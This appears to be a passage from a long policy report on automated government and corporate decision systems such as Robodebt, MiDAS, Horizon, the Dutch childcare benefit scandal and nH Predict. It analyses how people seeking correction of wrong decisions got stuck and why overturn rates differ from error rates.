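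Young and colleagues use "complexity" to mean many parts with many connections between them, which makes the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. Unemployment insurance fits this description because entitlement can depend on past earnings, the reason a job ended and whether the person is looking for another, and the former employer may dispute the claimant's version. A child's age is much easier to check against a database. The evidence is weaker than the evidence from Indiana, because states choose how much to automate, and those that automate more may differ in other ways. Still, complexity is a plausible reason why Norway can pay child benefit without a form while Michigan's MiDAS system got so many fraud charges wrong.

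It also suggests that an agency can make automation safer by simplifying the rules first. But simpler rules make fewer allowances for unusual circumstances, so someone may still have to help people whose cases don't fit the rules.

### Officials make mistakes too

All these comparisons depend on how good the replaced officials were. Daniels's description of Indiana's old offices was probably too harsh, since their error rates in food assistance were only slightly above the national average and below those in neighbouring Ohio and Michigan. But there is good evidence that human administration is often arbitrary.

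When people on food assistance renew their claim, the office assigns them an interview date, and those given a later date have less time to rearrange if they miss it. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that later dates reduced successful renewals by 22%, even though the date has nothing to do with whether someone is entitled to help. Most of those who lost their benefits soon came back, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. No algorithm caused these losses, and a system that renewed claims from existing records could have avoided the interview.

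The choice of official also matters. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, matched US disability applications to their examiners, some of whom were much more generous than others. They estimated that 23% of applicants were borderline cases whose outcome could depend on the examiner. Software that follows fixed rules would at least give two people with the same file the same answer. That answer might be wrong, but a consistent error is easier to find and argue about than one examiner's habits.

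Officials can also be prejudiced. In *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States, such as libraries and school districts. Senders with white-sounding names got a reply 72% of the time, and those with black-sounding names almost four percentage points less often. A simple online form accepts an application whatever the name on it, but a score trained on officials' past decisions might repeat their prejudice.

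### Help for people who never apply

The best argument for automation is that it can help people who never reach an official. Even a generous caseworker can't help someone who doesn't know that a benefit exists. Moynihan's *Can We Automate the Safety Net?* describes automatic enrolment, in which the government uses data it already holds to find eligible people and enrols them without an application, though they can opt out.

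The gains can be large. *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs* (Kleinman, 2026) examines the Combined Application Project, through which US states made it easier for elderly people on SSI to get food assistance. The project raised take-up by 8 to 13 percentage points, or about 17–24%. Of the formats states used, automatic enrolment was the most effective, according to Kleinman's earlier draft of September 2024.

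Massachusetts did the opposite and removed automation. The state had automatically enrolled some people in subsidised health insurance, then began requiring them to take one extra step to get covered. Shepard and Wagner (2025), in *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, found that this change cut enrolment by 33% and disproportionately excluded people who were young, healthy or poor. Automatic enrolment had spared people a task that many of them did not complete once it was required. The loss was bigger than the fall in food assistance in Indiana, though again the programmes are too different to compare directly.

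Automatic enrolment works best when an agency already has nearly all the information it needs. People on SSI have already proved that they are poor, so a food assistance office has little left to ask. It is much harder to enrol someone whose earnings change every week, or who appears in no database. Automatic enrolment can also spend money on people who need it less. In an Indonesian field experiment that Deshpande and Li discuss, requiring households to apply in person screened out more of those with higher incomes than automatic enrolment did.

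Automation might do the most good at renewal, since that is when Indiana lost its neediest recipients. State Medicaid agencies can check wage data and other records, and renew a person's cover without a form if the records show that they still qualify. In September 2023, however, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid announced that 30 states had been doing this wrongly. Their systems checked whole families together, so a child who still qualified could lose cover because a parent had not returned a form. Nearly half a million people, many of them children, were to get their cover back.

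That case supports both sides. One faulty rule cut off more people than any single caseworker could have, and many of the families presumably never knew that the renewal check was at fault. But once federal officials had identified the error, states could look for everyone it affected and restore their cover without waiting for each person to appeal. If a thousand caseworkers had each misread the rule differently, their errors would have been much harder to correct.

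### Is it better to have a human or a good machine?

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq makes a general case against assuming that a human decision is better in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four grounds for a right to have a person decide: accuracy across the whole population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for properly reasoned and individual treatment, and harm to others. He concludes that none of them supports such a right in general. He would prefer a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court.

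Huq's proposal is attractive in a case like MiDAS, because a court that examined the whole system could have found that most of its fraud charges were wrong and stopped it for everyone. Individual appeals help only the people who bring them. The proposal would do less for Ben, because the earnings feed behind his claim was right in the vast majority of cases and might well have passed a test of overall accuracy. He would still have needed a way to get his bank statement accepted. In principle, software could check the statement and recalculate the award without a human, but someone would have to build that into the system, and a right to good calibration alone wouldn't guarantee it.

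In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai point out that critics often compare software with an ideal official. Real officials get tired, forget things, have biases and work in organisations with their own failings. Their reasoning isn't transparent either, since nobody can inspect a caseworker's thoughts. Coglianese and Lai therefore argue that digital systems will in some cases be more accurate, faster and more consistent than the people they replace.

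Coglianese and Lai want agencies to decide case by case whether an automated system would demonstrably improve on the current process, so their argument doesn't commit them to defending what Indiana did. IBM's system would have failed that test in its first 12 counties, where food assistance rates fell by 10% within six months. The state added 47 more counties anyway, most of them before those six months were up.

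Agencies could test this properly by introducing a system in a few randomly chosen offices and waiting for the results, including how many people get errors corrected. They have plenty of opportunities to do so. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that some states are introducing AI-assisted chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. A good chatbot might have told Indiana's applicants which document was missing, which the rejection notices never did, but it might not have found someone to correct a wrong decision.

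## Which government systems resisted appeal, and at what point?

Five systems that ended in lawsuits or public inquiries provide better evidence about recourse than Indiana or the closed field offices. Inquiries rarely examine systems that work, so these cases can't show how often automation goes wrong, but they show in unusual detail where people seeking recourse got stuck.

| System | Period of the wrong decisions | People affected | Steps that mostly failed |
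|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | More than 400,000 | Contact, explanation, authority |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013–2015 | About 50,000 accused of fraud | Notice, explanation |
| Home-care algorithm, Arkansas | 2016–2018 | Thousands | Explanation, authority |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | 2005–2019 | More than 43,000 recognised parents | Explanation, authority |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | 1999–2015 | About 1,000 convicted, over 14,000 compensated | Explanation, authority |

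Staff had different powers in each place. In Australia and Michigan, the software produced most of its findings before any official looked at the case. In Arkansas, a nurse visited every person but could not change the result. Dutch tax officials and Post Office investigators could have overruled the computer but mostly didn't. Having people involved was not enough protection, since the Dutch and British systems took the longest to correct even though staff could overrule them.

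### Robodebt and MiDAS: the software decided first

The Australian government designed Robodebt to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual earnings figure from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the earnings they had reported were correct, and it demanded money from anyone who couldn't.

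Suppose, with invented figures, that a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year (13 fortnights) and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she has no job, truthfully reports no earnings, and receives benefits. The software averages her A$13,000 annual earnings over 26 fortnights, so it counts A$500 of undeclared earnings in each fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit ignores the first A$150 of earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that, the calculated overpayment is (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her earnings by A$500 in each fortnight she worked, but this doesn't cancel the error because she claimed no benefit then.

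Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits don't have them. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The department collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023).

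To object, people first had to find out what the debt was about. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for part of the scheme, gave no telephone number. Staff at the counter or on the phone often couldn't settle the matter. The department wanted payslips and bank statements, and it was checking earnings as far back as 2010–11. Unlike Ben, the Universal Credit claimant who had the right bank statement with him, many Australians had to find proof of their earnings from casual jobs years earlier.

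A formal review did not reliably stop the collectors either. An adviser's evidence, reproduced on a legal blog by barnoldlaw (2022), described a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment, although her record said that debt recovery was on hold. The agency first suggested that the calls were a scam, then admitted that its computer was starting them and that staff could not override it. Staff could only offer to reduce the amount she had to repay. The government also paid three private collection firms by commission, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, so they earned more by collecting a disputed debt than by questioning it.

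Some people got past these obstacles and won. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, that from 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn the department's decisions, made a series of rulings against averaging. The authority step worked for these appellants, but the scheme carried on. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, so the rulings stayed unpublished and the next person with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing that others had won.

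The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. A court case later settled the matter. In September 2019, while Victoria Legal Aid was challenging Deanna Amato's debt in the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Two months later, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

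A settlement in 2020 covered refunds, cancelled debts and A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million if the courts approved. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

Reform has been patchier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) wanted officials to track important tribunal rulings, the new tribunal to publish them, and parliament to consider a consistent law on automated decisions. It also said that agencies should not normally pursue a debt while someone is disputing it. Two years later, the welfare organisation ACOSS complained that agencies still collected disputed debts unless the person asked for a pause, according to Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented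 two years on*.

Michigan's unemployment agency had earlier made a similar mistake that affected fewer people but carried harsher penalties. Its MiDAS software looked for signs of fraud and sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire. Failing to return the form or choosing certain answers led to a finding of fraud, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a federal appeal judgment from 2023. The finding became final if the person did not protest within 30 days. The form gave no factual basis for the suspicion, and the penalty was four times the sum in question, according to the summary of an earlier ruling in midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

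Poor notice was probably the worst problem. The four plaintiffs in the 2023 case had stopped receiving benefits before the agency flagged them, so they had little reason to look out for its messages. OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported the state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, who therefore couldn't appeal in time. The state took people's tax refunds or part of their wages months or years later.

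The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. The agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70%. The well-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 flagged cases, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

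Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of all those from the period, had gone through an appeal. OPEN MINDS reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, which implies that about 92% of appealed findings were overturned. If that rate held for all 4,955 cases, appeals corrected roughly 4,600 findings, or about a tenth of those now known to be wrong, while about nine in ten wrong findings were never appealed.

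Most people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. The 85% therefore measures false accusations of fraud, and the share who owed nothing was lower. Averaging contributed to the errors here too. In 72% of the reversals in an early batch of the investigator cases, the agency had spread wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked for only part of it could appear to have worked while claiming benefits, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

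The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, after less than two years. A federal lawsuit led to an agreement that codified the change, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency then began refunding $20.8 million. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the state's Supreme Court had ruled that the plaintiffs in a class action were entitled to compensation, and that the attorney general had then settled for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, and about 3,000 people were to share the money, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The settlement covered only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, which left out many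 of those accused.

In the 2023 judgment, by contrast, the judges held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from being sued, partly because the plaintiffs could have appealed through several levels before the state took anything from them. The judges did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. Hardly any of Michigan's claimants used the generous rights they had on paper.

MiDAS remained in use. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, an audit covering 2020 to 2022 found that the system's rules still helped close fraud investigations, though staff reviewed the initial referrals by hand.

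### Arkansas: nurses who could assess but not decide

An Arkansas state programme pays carers to help elderly and disabled people at home, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and judged how many hours of care they needed. After that the nurse still visited and asked questions, but she no longer had the power to decide. An algorithm used the answers to put the person in a group with a fixed number of hours.

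*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), Colin Lecher's article for The Verge, describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needs help with most daily tasks. She had been getting 56 hours of care a week, and the algorithm cut that to 32. Dobbs had no trouble getting notice or reaching an official, since her nurse was sitting in her home. The nurse could see the effect of the cut but could neither change the number nor properly explain it.

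Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas learned how the calculation worked only after they sued and could question the people responsible for it. The software had failed to account for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. A nurse or hearing officer was unlikely to find these errors in one person's file, because the answers in the file were correct.

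The courts stopped the algorithm without deciding whether the hours of care it set were fair. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in favour of the plaintiffs. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the algorithm because the department had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. That ruling prevented further cuts under the algorithm but did not compensate anyone for the care they had gone without. The state changed how it set hours in 2019.

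The state had a reasonable argument for the change. Nurses' judgements varied, so two people with similar needs could get different hours, and some people gained hours under the algorithm. But the state could have kept most of that consistency and still let nurses depart from the result in unusual cases, whereas Dobbs's nurse could only enter the answers.

### Childcare benefit and Horizon: people sided with the system

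The Dutch officials who reviewed childcare benefit claims had more power than the Arkansas nurses. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and checked some claims afterwards. A risk-scoring model helped choose which claims to check, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. An official then examined each chosen claim. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official got no information about why the model had given the claim a high score. An official who knows only that a claim is "high risk" may start looking for something wrong with it, and automation bias probably made this worse.

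The way the tax authority reclaimed benefits mattered more than the model. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they hadn't paid all of their share or couldn't prove that they had, the authority often reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. To use invented figures, a parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own contribution had to repay the full €10,000. Officials believed that the law gave them no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, supported this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Joop's *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel*, an opinion piece that takes the parents' side, calls objections practically pointless, which was close to the truth as long as the highest court agreed with the tax authority.

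Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL eventually exposed the affair. The parliamentary inquiry's report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

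Palmen is now the minister in charge of redress, which is going slowly. About 69,000 people applied, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Each victim gets at least €30,000, according to the government's online announcement of these figures, Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Those who lost more, such as a house or a job, can ask for further compensation. About 9,000 of them were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to a quicker route, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026).

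Parents have since found that even a court order may not get them a decision. In June 2026 the Council of State ruled that decisions on actual damages had become completely stuck, and that fining the authority for missing deadlines only made things worse. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court, unusually, disagrees and still imposes penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, because without them parents would have no way to enforce a ruling.

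The government wants every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that most of them choose was handling about 300 applications a month in September 2026, and Palmen says it needs to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines, according to Enneking's (2026) *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*.

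The ministry may also have wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, nearly half of all those it recognised. The newspaper NRC based this finding on seven people close to the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry won't ask for the money back. Senior officials and politicians had apparently ignored internal warnings about this too, and the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims.

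The state-owned British Post Office introduced its Horizon accounting system in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of its branches and had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. Software errors caused some of these shortfalls. Courts convicted about 1,000 people over sixteen years, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, thinks there is a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.

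Notice and contact partly worked, because subpostmasters knew about the shortfalls and could telephone a helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times without getting an explanation. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, lost in the High Court in 2007, and went bankrupt after the judge ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

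The law of evidence made it harder to defend such a case. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then returned to the older presumption that a machine works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. This is sensible for most machines, since proving that every till and speed camera worked would prolong many trials. But a subpostmaster could produce evidence against Horizon only from its technical records, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, held those records. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

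Some of the people who could have corrected the mistakes knew they were possible. Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon could make errors, and that some employees knew of bugs in the version that replaced it in 2010. But the Post Office kept telling courts that the figures were reliable.

It took a joint lawsuit by 555 subpostmasters to expose the faults in the Post Office's Horizon software. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but most of the others stood until 2024. After a television drama made the scandal famous that January, parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions in bulk instead of leaving each person to appeal.

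Even the Act has not reached everyone. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), which covers a report by MPs, reports that 611 convictions have been quashed under the Act. Another 174 people had not answered letters asking for information needed to establish whether it covered them. A lawyer for claimants suggested that many of them were too frightened or mistrustful to respond. People whom an institution has wrongly prosecuted may no longer want to open its letters, so one failure can lead to another years later.

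The government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. It has settled 87% of the Horizon claims it has received, and the scheme for people with convictions will close to new applications in July 2027. It is also opening independent reviews for people whose claims failed for lack of evidence or who think they accepted too little. Fujitsu has admitted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing when the MPs reported in March. The DWP, which runs Universal Credit, prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters itself, and campaigners were still complaining in July about delays to its review of those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions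 reviews* (2026).

### Would it have happened without the software?

Harsh policies and dishonest managers may have done the damage in these cases, with the software incidental, and Robodebt offers a good deal of support for this view. The Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that averaging would need a change in the law, according to LSJ, a magazine for Australian lawyers. The proposal that went to Cabinet that March did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues while they prepared the proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

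If those officials had been frank, Robodebt would probably have ended in 2015 or 2017. But they could not have done nearly as much harm with paper files. Before the scheme, officers checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the passages of the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). At that rate, they would have checked roughly 90,000 in the time Robodebt took to raise debts against more than 400,000 people. Automation also removed the people most likely to notice that the policy was bad. An officer who looked at the student's file might have rung her employer and learned when she had worked.

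The Michigan figures come closest to separating the effects of faulty software from those of unsound agency policies. The agency later reversed 44% of the findings in cases that an investigator had handled and 85% of the rest, which suggests that both causes contributed. Investigators should have caught nearly all the false accusations if only the software was at fault, and should have made little difference if only the policies were. The comparison is rough because the agency did not choose at random which cases to refer to investigators, and the referred cases may have been stronger.

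The Arkansas case can be explained without assuming that anyone was dishonest. Dobbs might also have lost her care if the state had printed a chart of fixed hours and forbidden nurses to depart from it. The miscoding of cerebral palsy is harder to imagine with a paper chart, because every nurse in the state would have had to make the same mistake.

The Dutch case is the one in which human decisions, more than automation, explain the harm. The rule that reclaimed a whole year's benefit came from an interpretation of the law, officials applied it, and judges upheld it. The risk model unfairly affected which families came under suspicion, but it did not decide how much they had to repay. With only paper files, the same officials could have ruined a similar number of families, though probably not all the same ones.

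Errors in the Post Office's Horizon software caused the false shortfalls, but managers turned them into a disaster. If the Post Office had taken the first hundred calls to its helpline seriously, it could have fixed the bugs and refunded the money, and few people outside the organisation would have heard of Horizon.

A human reviewer with the power to override the system would therefore have helped Dobbs or the Australian student a lot, but would not have helped at the Post Office, because the reviewer there would have worked for the managers who were defending the figures.

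In most of these cases, the challenge that eventually worked was aimed at the whole method and came from outsiders who could demand to see the records. The Arkansas lawyers found the coding errors because a lawsuit let them question the people behind the algorithm, and the subpostmasters won partly because the court made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's logs of known errors. The Australian Ombudsman was also an outsider, but he had to rely largely on what officials chose to tell him, and he concluded that Robodebt was lawful. The Royal Commission later recommended giving his office stronger powers to obtain information and legally requiring agencies to help it.

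## What happens when a company's automated system makes the mistake?

A private company's customers can rarely count on a public inquiry, and some have no right of appeal beyond what the company chooses to offer. But they can sometimes take their business elsewhere, which Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas could not do.

### Denied care: nH Predict and Cigna

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About 33 million of its members are covered through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility. In 2023, former patients and the heirs of others sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the software in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying for care.

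UnitedHealth denies this. Its subsidiary Optum says that the tool is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

No court has yet decided who is right. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the main question is now whether the company kept that promise, and the quality of nH Predict's estimates is secondary.

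The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid the coordinators who recommend care. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules and source code, so the patients' lawyers will probably find it harder than the Arkansas lawyers did to discover an error in the calculation itself.

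Some outside evidence supports the patients, though no court has tested it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes a report by the health news site STAT, which claimed that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's estimate. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If STAT is right, the staff had almost no discretion. A Senate investigation also found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't show that the extra denials were wrong or that the software caused them, since naviHealth presumably also brought its own staff and working methods.

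The case is moving slowly. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for the question of whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. In August, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Some of the patients have died, and for them a verdict could at most bring money to their heirs.

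The dispute over Cigna, another large insurer, concerns denials that doctors did sign. The news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software picked out claims in which the test didn't match an accepted diagnosis, and that the company's doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in California in the summer of 2023. Cigna disputes the report. It says that the process speeds up payment for routine tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. If ProPublica is right, the software had in effect decided these claims before a doctor looked at them, and patients were billed for tests that an appeal might have got covered.

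Neither dispute shows how often insurers wrongly refuse care. The best national figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health research organisation that covers all refusals to approve treatment in advance, automated or not. In 2024 the insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000). About 3.6 million refusals went unchallenged.

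A denial rate alone doesn't show how often an insurer refuses its members' requests, because some insurers handle more requests per member than others. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and its competitor Elevance only 4.2%, but Elevance handled three requests per member and UnitedHealth only one. Both therefore refused about 13 requests for every 100 members. Humana, with 2.2 requests per member and a denial rate of 5.8%, also refused about 13, while Centene refused about 36.

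### Why a high overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, but people easily mistake it for the share of all decisions that were wrong. The complaint against UnitedHealth made this mistake when it alleged that nH Predict had a 90% error rate, based on the reversal of about 90% of appealed denials.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 of them and win 80 times. If every appeal decision is correct, 80 of the appealed denials were wrong. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 80 to 980, an error rate of 8% to 98%.

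| Unappealed denials that were wrong (*u*) | Wrong denials, of 1,000 | Error rate | Wrong denials put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 170 | 17% | 47% |
| 40% | 440 | 44% | 18% |
| 80% | 800 | 80% | 10% |
| 100% | 980 | 98% | 8% |

The overturn rate is 80% in every row. It matches the error rate only if the denials that weren't appealed were wrong just as often as those that were. Doctors probably appeal more often when they are sure of a case, which would make the unappealed denials more likely to be correct. But the sickest patients, and those with nobody to help them, may be the least able to appeal, however good their case is.

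Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings by MiDAS is a rare check on decisions that nobody challenged. About 70% of them were wrong, compared with roughly 92% of the appealed ones, so people who appealed had better cases, but not by a wide margin. MiDAS was an unusually bad system, so its figures are a poor guide to error rates at health insurers.

The share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and according to KFF, insurers overturned more than 80% of the appealed refusals every year. If patients had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped. The consistently high rate suggests that many strong cases still go unappealed, although insurers may also have changed what they refused over those years.

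Even the figure of 80 wrong denials in the example depends on what counts as a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. In that case, the insurer's first answer was reasonable given the information it had, and the appeal succeeded because the doctor sent the missing documents, though the patient still had to wait for treatment.

A low overturn rate also doesn't show that a company treats people well, because an insurer could lower its rate by rejecting more appeals. Kaiser changed 51% of the refusals that its members appealed, while Centene changed 95.5%. Centene may be more careless with its first decisions or more willing to admit a mistake.

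An insurer could estimate its real error rate by re-examining a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If it checked 200 of the 900 in the example and found 50 wrong, it could estimate about 225 wrong among the 900 and 305 in total, give or take about 50. The government does not collect Medicare Advantage denials by type of treatment, although it is running a pilot this year. For now, it can't tell from its figures how often insurers refuse to pay for a nursing facility, the issue in the UnitedHealth case.

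### Locked out of Facebook and Instagram

On 24 September 2026, Jasmine Ault of Toronto found that Meta had shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts without warning. The Canadian Press and CBC News both spoke to her, and SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) combines their reports. Her Facebook profile was 20 years old. One of her Instagram accounts dated from 2011, and another was for her dog.

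Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules", but not which rule it had broken. She stayed up for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Minutes after she pressed the appeal button, Meta told her the case was closed and she could not appeal again. After that, only AI chatbots answered her, and they couldn't solve the problem. When The Canadian Press published its story five days after the ban, she had still not reached a person. Meta did not answer the agency's questions directly and referred it to a blog post about support, which included news of an AI support assistant.

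Meta notified Ault of the decision, but she got no useful contact or explanation and never found anyone with the authority to change it. Hers is the only detailed account, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether she broke a rule. Meta may have some reason to keep quiet, since telling real abusers exactly what gave them away would help them avoid detection next time, but that is a poor reason for not even naming the rule.

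Reaching a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a better result. Slashdot quotes a BBC report about a man who was banned from Instagram. A human moderator apparently checked the ban in June 2025 and upheld it. At the end of July Instagram restored his account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Then, hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him from Instagram again and from Facebook for the first time. Two days later he got Facebook back, but not Instagram. His correction, like the refunds of Victoria's Universal Credit deductions, didn't last.

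Many others tell similar stories. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to TechRound, and Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Eric Cunningham, a Chicago teacher facing the same accusation, said Meta rejected his appeal within minutes (CBS News, *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). He and another banned user then paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that is supposed to include direct customer support, but say they still got no help. A restaurant owner suspects that Meta banned her for posting a video of her staff with the words "love these kids" (Boston 25 News, *‘More than devastating’*).

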